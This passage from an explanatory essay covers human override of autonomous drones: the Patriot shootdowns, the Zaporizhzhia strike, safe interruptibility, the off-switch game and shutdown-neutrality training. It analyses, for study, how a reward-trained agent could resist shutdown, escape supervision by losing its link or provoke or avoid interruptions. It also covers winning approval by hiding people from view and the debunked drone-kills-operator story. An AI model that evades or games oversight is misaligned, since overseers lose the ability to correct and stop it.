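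Training helps to some extent. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that makes an operator comfortable with a drone could therefore increase automation bias.

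Skitka and colleagues also found in later experiments that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy, but that crews of two did no better than individuals. A second signature on an approval form may not help much if both people see the same recommendation.

These experiments took place in simulators, where nobody could die. Real danger might make operators more careful, but it also leaves them more tired and short of time. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not amount to control as AI identifies and recommends more targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This also applies to weapons that cannot fire by themselves, since a person who approves every recommendation without checking it adds very little control.

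### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The shootdowns show that an override can fail even when the crew has a link to the weapon and a duty to supervise it. They were not failures of reinforcement learning, because Patriot's software followed criteria that engineers had written.

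In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They fired, killing both people on board. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

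In April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) recounts that the system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not mean for them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew that shot down the Tornado had approved a mistaken classification, while in this case people did not realize that the system would fire without further approval.

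A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, even a small error rate was dangerous, and neither the crews nor the software was prepared for a sky in which almost everything was friendly. The task force recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

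Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they target equipment and defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The practical reason is that a person may be unable to approve each shot when several missiles arrive together. But the supervisor also has the least time to notice a mistake in these conditions.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target by itself. The newspaper's account, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other drones.

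The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. These are small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain that the drone could compare with its camera picture to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise.

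According to this account, an operator assigned the drone a particular petrol station before launch, and the drone picked a final target there, such as propane tanks, as it approached. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded close to the station before reaching its target. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

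*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

The evidence comes mainly from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed their modules, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which establishes what hardware the drones carried but not what that hardware was used to decide. The missing antennas are stronger evidence that nobody was steering, especially since some of the drones had not exploded and were largely intact.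 The claim that the drone selected its own final target depends more on the Ukrainian experts' reading of its code.

The account describes a recognition system trained to pick out particular objects. It does not mention reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that an agent learned a harmful policy from reward. It is relevant to override because nobody could call the drone back once it was in the air, whether a person had walked up to a pump or a building was blocking its path.

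A radio link might not have saved anyone, though. A person apparently made the most important decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. An operator watching the video might have aborted when people appeared, or might have steered round the building and hit the propane tanks. Even a stop button that works perfectly can't prevent a strike if the operator wants it to go ahead.

It is unclear whether this drone was autonomous under the American definitions. If the operator had selected the tanks at that station and the drone homed in on them, it could count as semi-autonomous, like some missiles that lock on after launch. If the operator had chosen only a place and a type of target, and the drone searched for any object of that type, it was autonomous. The same code could fit either description, depending on what else was in view when the drone began to search.

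Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems that select targets independently, Meduza reports. The tests were in Russian-annexed Crimea, and no deaths from them had been reported by late August. Ukraine says Russia had been testing its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Until now, both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

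### When the link fails

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so a drone that depends on an operator stops receiving instructions and the operator can no longer see what it is doing. A drone without an antenna cannot be jammed this way, which gives armies a strong incentive to build drones that work without a radio link. According to the Congressional Research Service, one expected advantage of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent.

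Jamming is also most likely in places where a drone will meet other surprises. An army jams the areas it is defending, where it may also have set up decoys and moved its vehicles since the last reconnaissance flight. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 100 of 1,000 flights, and 20% of those flights encounter something unfamiliar, compared with 2% of the other 900. An operator can then reach the drone on 90% of all flights, but on only 18 of the 38 that encounter something unfamiliar. Judging the override by the link's overall reliability would make it look almost twice as useful as it is in those situations.

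Civil drones have a milder form of the problem. A tower block can weaken the delivery drone's radio link and create gusts around its corners, so the drone may lose contact with its dispatcher where the wind is hardest to predict. Its engineers also need a fallback for a lost link, but a drone that turns for home near the playground may fly over the children.

Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure that designers must consider. If a weapon can't complete an engagement as its commander intended, the directive allows it to request operator input or stop. Without a link to the operator, it can only stop. But it must first detect that something is wrong, and part of the operator's job was to catch problems the weapon couldn't detect.

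### Control before launch

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that people can control a weapon without being able to override it in flight. On this view, a commander who limits the weapon to one place, a short time and one type of target has already made the decisions that matter. Those limits work without a communications link or an operator's attention. The American policy of human judgement over how, when, where and why a weapon is used is based on this idea.

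The reply works well for the delivery drone. A dispatcher who allows the direct route only at night protects the children on every daytime flight, and has minutes in an office to make that decision instead of nine seconds during a gust. The limit protects the children even from mistakes that a supervisor would be too slow to stop.

But a limit set in advance can only use what people knew when they set it. Under the night rule, the drone flies over the patients once the playground becomes a field hospital. A limit is more likely to go out of date if it covers a larger area or a longer time. Suppose an important change, such as a family taking shelter or a market opening, happens on average once a day in each square kilometre. If a weapon may search one square kilometre for ten minutes, the chance of such a change during the search is 0.7%. If it may search 20 square kilometres for an hour,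 the chance is more than half. Both weapons are under human control in the American sense, but the person who launches the first one has a much better idea of what it will find.

The type of target matters too. A limit such as "warships in this stretch of open sea" leaves few civilians for the weapon to confuse with its target, and Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in such uncluttered places. "Propane tanks at this petrol station" is a narrower limit, but there are people at the pumps. If the Ukrainian account is right, the operator in Zaporizhzhia had limited the drone to one location and one type of object, and three civilians nearby still died.

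## Training an agent that does not resist being stopped

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

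The drone attack on its operator never happened, even in a simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no details of where the thought experiment came from, and Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation...* (2023) rated the widely shared version false. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to know that.

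### What would have to be true

Training can produce a drone that avoids vetoes only if vetoes reduce its reward. Suppose the dispatcher vetoes the delivery drone's direct route just after take-off on half of its flights, and the drone then takes the detour. It earns 4 points when it flies the direct route and 0 when it takes the detour, an average of 2. A seven-move path that starts behind a tower block, where the radio link drops out, earns 3 points every time because no veto arrives. Training will favour that path, although nobody rewarded the drone for losing contact.

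If the dispatcher vetoed fewer than one direct flight in four, the drone would earn more points by staying in contact. The incentive to escape supervision is therefore strongest when the dispatcher objects most often. Subtracting points for flying behind that tower block would repeat the mistake in Hamilton's story, because another building may block the signal too.

The simulator must also let the agent affect the operator or the link. For Hamilton's story to work, the programmers would have had to model the operator as something a weapon can destroy, and let attacks go ahead when nobody answered. That is an odd design for a drone that needs approval, because a dead operator can't give it. The War Zone also asked why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible, for instance with a geofence.

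Finally, the agent can learn the trick only if it tries it during training, because the algorithm can only reinforce what a simulated drone has done. This is a weak safeguard when the trick is short. If the path behind the tower block starts with five particular moves, a drone choosing at random among four directions finds it on average once in 1,024 attempts. With 8,192 simulated drones, as Saj and colleagues ran in parallel, about eight would find it in the first round of flights. A particular sequence of 20 moves would come up about once in a trillion attempts, unless smaller steps towards it also earned reward.

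Engineers can remove much of the incentive by having the drone treat silence as a refusal. If the delivery drone takes the detour whenever it loses the link, the path behind the tower block earns −1 point instead of 3. But the drone still earns more when the dispatcher agrees, so training may instead teach it ways to win approval, such as sending the request while trees hide the people below.

### Learning as if nobody had intervened

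Overrides during training can distort what an agent learns even if it never interferes with the operator or the link. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The average reward for an outdoor trip is therefore only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners think the outdoor work is more important.

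Agents can also learn to provoke an override. For example, if the only open route is a 14-move detour, the delivery drone's flight is worth −4 points, while being stopped at the depot is worth 0. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the aim as agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. An agent is interruptible in this sense if its learning gives it no reason to do either.

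Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to have the override replace the agent's action for a while, for example with an order to land. Whether this biases the agent then depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

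Suppose the delivery drone has made its first move on the direct route. It will earn 5 more points if it flies on, or lose 1 point if the dispatcher makes it land immediately, which happens on 75% of these flights.

| Algorithm | Estimated value of setting out on the direct route | Route learned |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −1 + 5 = 4 | Direct |
| Sarsa | −1 + (0.25 × 5) + (0.75 × −1) = −0.5 | Detour, worth 0 |
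| Modified Sarsa | −1 + 5 = 4 | Direct |

Q-learning ignores the forced landings because it updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the drone actually did. Sarsa uses the action the drone took, so the forced landings affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa replaces the forced action in the calculation with one drawn from the agent's own policy, so its estimates match those of Q-learning in the long run.

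In this example, though, the dispatcher was probably landing the drone because of the children, and only ordinary Sarsa learned to avoid the playground. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written the correct reward, so the agent can learn nothing about its task from an interruption, just as it can learn nothing about it from the rain. If the reward leaves out the playground, an agent that ignores interruptions will keep choosing the direct route, and the dispatcher will have to keep stopping it.

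The proof also relies on conditions that no real drone meets. The number of states must be finite, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible if a crash can destroy the drone. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely many times while gradually reducing its random exploration.

To leave room for that exploration, the agent must sometimes ignore the stop button. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of obeying it in a given state is at most

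1 − c/√n

where n is the number of visits to that state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent ignores 10% of stop orders on its hundredth visit and 1% on its ten-thousandth. That is acceptable in a simulator but not over a town.

Drone controllers often learn by methods that the proof doesn't cover. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimisation, among those that are not safely interruptible without a change. When drones learn as a group, interruptions can also alter the joint policy they learn, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

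A simpler solution for a drone whose policy stays fixed in flight is to train it without interruptions and add the override afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong accept this and say the difficulty arises for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

The difficulty returns if the company trains the next version on flight records that include overrides. Deleting the interrupted flights may not help, because it can introduce another bias. If the dispatcher stops drones mainly in gusts, for example, the remaining records will make the direct route look calmer than it is.

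### The off-switch game

An agent could instead treat a veto as evidence about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a game between a robot and a person. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

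Suppose the delivery drone's plan is to fly direct with an urgent heart. The plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, because there may be people on the playground. These numbers measure the good or harm to people, so they are separate from the 4 points the drone earns in training. If the drone acts alone, the plan is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

on average. If it waits for a dispatcher who never makes a mistake, the dispatcher allows the good plans and stops the bad ones, so the average is

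0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The drone gains 4 by keeping its off switch working. Switching itself off would be worth 0, so it has no reason to do that either.

If the dispatcher wrongly stops a good plan or allows a bad one with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

With a dispatcher error rate of 10%, the value of waiting is still 6.8. Once the rate exceeds one third, the drone does better by acting alone. If the dispatcher approves everything, waiting and acting alone both have a value of 4. The game also assumes that delay does no harm. If waiting harmed the patient by more than 4 points, acting alone would be better even with a faultless dispatcher.

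An agent that is certain its plan is good expects a payoff of 10 whether it acts alone or asks a dispatcher who never errs. If the dispatcher sometimes errs, the agent expects less than 10 from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Withholding the switch is sensible as long as the car's certainty is justified.

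Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the delivery drone's plan is good 80% of the time, but the drone estimates 99%. It would then calculate that asking is worthwhile only if the dispatcher errs less than about 2% of the time. With a dispatcher who errs 10% of the time, the drone would act alone and achieve 4 on average, when asking would have achieved 6.8. Overconfidence of this kind is more likely in unfamiliar situations.

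An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is like the certain robot, because it maximises a fixed reward and nothing the dispatcher does counts as evidence that the reward is wrong. To behave like the uncertain robot, it would need an estimate of what people want and a way to update that estimate when someone objects.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent can be too uncertain about what people want. An agent with no idea what they want can't choose a plan worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of plans available. In the paper's game, the agent's only source of information is the person's answer. A drone that could learn more by flying on and looking at the playground might gain by disabling the switch first and deciding later.

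Later work has mostly confirmed the role of uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of its goal and knows the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. In the delivery example, even a drone with the correct 80% estimate does better acting alone if the dispatcher errs 40% of the time.

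### When each side sees something different

The original game assumes that the person has all the information the robot has. But a dispatcher may know about the field hospital without seeing everything the drone's camera shows, while the drone detects tents but has no information about their use. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases the robot's best choice can be to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

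Their example is a software assistant that deletes files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

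If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which version the code is. The person's best choice is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the person knows from the request that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.75.

Giving the person more information can even make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the best assistant always asks when the person sees only part of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the best average result rises from 1 to about 1.33. Garber and colleagues find similar effects when the person and the assistant can exchange a limited number of messages.

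A better map for the dispatcher would therefore improve the best possible results, but it might not make the drone ask more often. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are, and they assume that asking has no drawbacks and that the two sides have the same goal. If a company wants a person to judge every flight over a crowd, it should require the drone to ask and accept a somewhat lower score. The shared score may leave out things people care about, including having a say.

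### Agents with no stake in when they stop

Other proposals try to make the agent indifferent to being stopped. They respond to the theoretical worry that an agent can achieve most goals more easily while it is running. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews a version of this argument in which shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, including being switched off. If the four states had random rewards, being switched off would be the best choice only a quarter of the time.

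An early proposal was to give the agent the reward it loses by being stopped. If the dispatcher stops the delivery drone when it has 5 points still to earn, the drone receives 5 points. The amount has to be accurate, because the drone would gain by provoking the dispatcher if it received 6 points, and by avoiding the order if it received 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that, at best, this approach makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The drone therefore has no reason either to damage the link or to protect it.

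In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead train agents to have no preference about how long they run, meaning that the agents choose at random between a short and a long run. They also train the agents to do as well as possible in whatever time they have. Their work builds on a simpler experiment by Thornley and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*.

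Their agents move around grids of up to 25 squares and collect coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent goes through the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and the reward for each run is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected ÷ most coins possible in a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. A perfect third run earns 0.9 if it is short again and about 1.11 if it is long. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

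In the October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, agents trained this way with proximal policy optimisation scored 0.75 for neutrality on grids they had not seen. A score of 1 means an even split between two lengths, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices stop the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

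They also trained four language models and tested whether the models would give up points to change when they were shut down. In one example, a model would score 3 if it stopped early and 9 if it stopped late, with a 65% chance of an early stop. It could cut that chance to 25% by accepting 2 points less in either case. This would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should refuse because it would score lower whether it stopped early or late. The neutral models made such trades 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained on an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 percentage points less often when there was little to gain.

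Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers a coin worth 4, an ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the long run's coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with the best run of the same length.

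Cullen and colleagues know about this gap. They hope that an agent trained to choose randomly between known run lengths will behave normally when it can't control how long it runs, and won't give anything up to run longer.

The objection applies to the delivery drone if it switches itself off on arrival, because the direct route then gives a run of 6 moves and the detour one of 10. A neutral drone would fly the direct route half the time, whatever the risk to the playground. To prevent this, its engineers would have to keep it running equally long on either route, so that only an override changed the length of the run.

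Thorstad also questions the argument from random rewards, because designers don't choose rewards at random and trained agents carry over much of what they have learned to new situations. Even an agent that wants to continue might stop on request, as Thorstad's dog will eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. Thorstad is mainly criticising predictions of catastrophe from advanced AI. The point about the dog is persuasive for an agent that has learned to respond to requests, but less so for a drone whose observations don't include them.

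### What a small flight controller can learn

The controller that Saj and colleagues trained observes only its own motion. It has no information about an operator, so it can't learn to deceive or attack one. It can still learn to avoid being stopped if stops reduce its reward and its movements affect when stops happen.

When the agent crashes in simulation, it loses points and the training flight ends, so it already learns to avoid this automatic stop, as its designers intended. If a safety pilot's interventions also ended training flights, the agent would learn to avoid whatever tended to come before them, which might be dangerous flying or just flying close to the pilot.

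Neither the off-switch game nor neutrality training would help such a controller much, because it doesn't estimate what people want or choose how long it runs. Engineers can do more by sending stop orders straight to the conventional controller that drives the motors, so that the learned policy can't refuse them, whatever it has learned. The policy could still prevent an order from arriving by flying somewhere with no signal, but an agent that only holds a position or follows a given path has little opportunity to do so.

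An agent that chooses routes has much more opportunity to avoid being stopped, especially if it observes signal strength or decides when to ask for approval. It can learn the seven-move path behind the tower block without any concept of a dispatcher if losing the link earned it more reward on enough training flights. Engineers therefore have to check how much reward a route planner loses when it is vetoed in training, and what the drone does when nobody answers.

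Using a language model to plan a drone's missions would raise further concerns, because current language-model agents sometimes work around restrictions. Neutrality training may eventually help with this, but Cullen and colleagues' language models only chose between written options and never controlled a drone.

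## Testing the drone and deciding where it may fly

Before the delivery drone carries hearts over a town, someone has to judge whether its test record is good enough. Even a record with no failures supports only a limited claim, and only about conditions like those in the tests.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the drone breaks its rule on a fraction p of flights, and the result of one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers often want a test that a drone with an unacceptable p would pass by luck at most 5% of the time, which they call 95% confidence. They therefore need

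(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a drone commits a breach on fewer than 5% of flights, testers need 59 flights without a breach. A drone with a 5% breach rate has a 5.1% chance of completing 58 flights without one and a 4.8% chance of completing 59. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, testers need 29,956 flights. For a small unacceptable rate p, the number of flights is roughly 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3.

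If the drone commits one breach during testing, the engineers need 93 flights instead of 59 to support the claim that it strays on fewer than 5% of flights. They also have to decide in advance how they will test. If they build 14 versions that each stray on 5% of flights and test them one after another, there is about an even chance that at least one will complete 59 clean flights by luck.

At ten minutes each, 30,000 flights take 5,000 hours. Even then, the result would be consistent with a breach every ten days at a company that makes 1,000 deliveries a day.

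The formula also assumes that the test flights are a fair sample of the real ones. If strong gusts affect one delivery in a hundred, there is a 55% chance that 59 test flights will include no strong gusts. No number of flights in the old town can show how the drone will behave in the windier one, where the same policy strays three times as often.

### Searching for failures

A simulator can run 30,000 deliveries quickly, but most will be uneventful. Engineers can instead keep the policy fixed and use a second program to search for conditions that make the policy fail. This program sets the speed, direction and timing of a gust, runs the flight, and records how close the drone came to the playground. It then varies the settings that brought the drone closest.

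Twenty wind speeds, 36 directions and 60 possible moments give 43,200 combinations. If ten of them push the drone over the playground, testing combinations at random will find one about once in 4,320 attempts. A search that follows near misses can be much faster if the danger builds up gradually. It has no near misses to follow if a single wind direction causes the failure and the neighbouring directions cause no trouble.

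Because the search program chooses difficult conditions, 40 breaches in 500 flights would not necessarily mean that the drone fails on 8% of deliveries. To estimate the overall failure rate, the engineers have to estimate how common those conditions are. For example, a gust that makes the drone stray half the time, but affects only one delivery in 5,000, adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, since it may have tested the wrong situations. Like training by regret, it can't expose a failure that is missing from the simulator or that the written measure doesn't count.

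### From an empty field to a town

Real flights can reveal errors in the simulator. Engineers usually start where a failure would harm nobody, perhaps over an empty field with a playground's outline marked on the grass. Before flying near the public, they might add dummies, stronger wind and a longer route, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a problem. The learned agents that flew the X-62A had similar safeguards, with automatic limits and pilots on board.

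Safety-pilot takeovers can make the test record look better than it should. Suppose the pilot takes over on three of 62 flights because the drone is heading for the outline. If the team leaves those flights out as incomplete, it has 59 clean flights and can apparently report a breach rate below 5%. If it counts each takeover as a breach, it can only report a rate below about 12%. Counting every takeover may be too harsh, since some of those drones might have turned in time, but leaving them all out is worse.

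Staged trials also test the drone only in situations that the team has thought of. A trial with dummies on a field can show whether the camera detects people, but not whether the drone should fly over a funeral.

### Seventeen questions

Structured questions can expose gaps that flight results don't show. SAFE-RL, a framework developed by Dearstyne and colleagues, has 17 questions about readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Developers must give evidence for each answer. Dearstyne and colleagues use questions to make developers examine their decisions more critically, because a conventional safety case argues for a claim such as "the drone avoids people", which can reinforce its writers' existing beliefs.

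Asked whether the person overseeing the system can see the factors that most affect its safety, a developer working on keeping drones apart described a display that shows each drone's proposed path, the minimum distances between drones and a warning when a drone is stuck. An expert working on small ground vehicles answered that only the people training them oversaw them in use, a gap that good test results could hide.

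The framework has no pass mark, and an answer may describe equipment the team only plans to build. Two of the three people who tried it were co-authors of the paper, so there is little evidence about how well it works for a company in a hurry. Only one of its 17 questions is about enforcing constraints, and that question concerns risks the team has already anticipated, so a team could answer all 17 well and still have a playground rule that doesn't cover the school sports day.

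### Making the job smaller

An operator can limit the drone to situations like those in its training and tests instead of testing it for every situation. Engineers call the permitted conditions the drone's operational design domain.

Suppose the drone may fly in five bands of wind speed, at four times of day and over three kinds of neighbourhood. To support "below 5%" separately for each of the 60 combinations, the engineers need 3,540 clean flights. If the operator allows only the two calmest wind bands, one time of day and one kind of neighbourhood, they need 118, but a heart may then have to travel by road on a windy night.

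| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Only approved routes | A street market opens under one of them |
| Weather | Wind below 8 metres a second | A tower block creates stronger gusts |
| Duration | At most ten minutes in the air | A crowd gathers within five |
| People below | No flight over groups of more than five | The camera misses people under trees |
| Type of target, for an armed drone | Only warships at sea | A recogniser mistakes a hospital ship for a warship |

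A limit on wind speed is easy to check during the flight, but checking a limit on the number of people below depends on the camera. Even in familiar weather, the people below may look different from those in the drone's training. The operator may therefore have to keep the drone away from whole areas instead of relying on it to recognise each gathering.

### How civil authorities approve drones

In Europe, a delivery drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight normally needs approval for the specific operation. Operators often prepare the application with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. They use the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to estimate the danger to people on the ground. Precautions such as flying over fewer people can lower this danger. Operators separately estimate the risk of meeting another aircraft. The two results together determine how much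 evidence of safety the operator must provide.

In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues argue that this approach could make learned software easier to approve. Standards for crewed aircraft require engineers to trace and verify each requirement, which seems impossible for a trained network, and nobody has settled how to estimate the failure rate of a learned component. They suggest approving a narrow operation instead, such as daytime flights only. A separate monitor, which engineers can certify, would check during flight that the drone stays within the limits and trigger a safety measure if it doesn't.

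This seems promising for limits on position, time and height. But population figures show where people usually are, so an operator who relies on them may plan a route over a field on the day of a festival unless someone checks what is happening there.

In the United States, Part 107 also requires most commercial pilots of drones up to 55 pounds to keep them in sight unless they obtain a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Regulators amended Part 107 in 2021 to allow some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The line-of-sight requirement applies whether engineers wrote the drone's controller by hand or trained it.

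The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a further rule, Part 108, in August 2025. It would replace case-by-case waivers with a standard approval process for low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight, including deliveries but not passenger transport (DLA Piper, 2025). The FAA missed a deadline of 1 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way when a drone meets a crewed plane. A drone rewarded in training for following one convention could fly into danger under the other.

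The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until it takes effect, Part 107 and its waivers remain the usual route for small commercial drones. The FAA also plans trials at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

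### When the wind rises halfway

A drone can take off within its limits and be outside them a few minutes later. European operators plan for this by defining areas around the intended flight path. If the drone leaves the planned area, it follows a contingency procedure, such as turning back. If it also leaves the contingency area, the operator may have to end the flight at once, so a buffer on the ground is set aside for the drone to fall in. A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so a drone flying at 60 metres needs a 60-metre buffer.

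Changes in the weather are harder to contain. Suppose the delivery drone flies at 15 metres a second through the air, with a tailwind of 5. It covers three kilometres in two and a half minutes and should need five minutes to return. If the wind rises to 10 metres a second just as it turns back, the return takes ten minutes. A drone whose monitor sends it home whenever the wind exceeds 8 metres a second could then run out of battery over the town. The operator can prevent this by requiring a larger reserve, by basing the decision to take off on the worst wind in the forecast, or by arranging landing places along the route.

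A monitor can respond only to limits it can measure, so it would not react if the playground became a field hospital during the flight.

### The case for banning unpredictable weapons

An enemy has good reason to make real conditions differ from those in the tests, for instance by using decoys or false signals. Some people therefore argue that certain armed drones should not enter service. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended that all states adopt new binding rules, according to its *Autonomous weapons*. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

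The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that users of an autonomous weapon must judge before launch whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, because they do not choose the exact target, time or place of a strike. They cannot make that judgment if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. The law already forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC compares using an unpredictable autonomous weapon to "blind firing".

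The ICRC names weapons that use machine learning as likely examples, and is particularly concerned about those that can change how they work after launch. But under its definition, as under the American directive's, a drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it has learned to fly or to follow a target someone has chosen.

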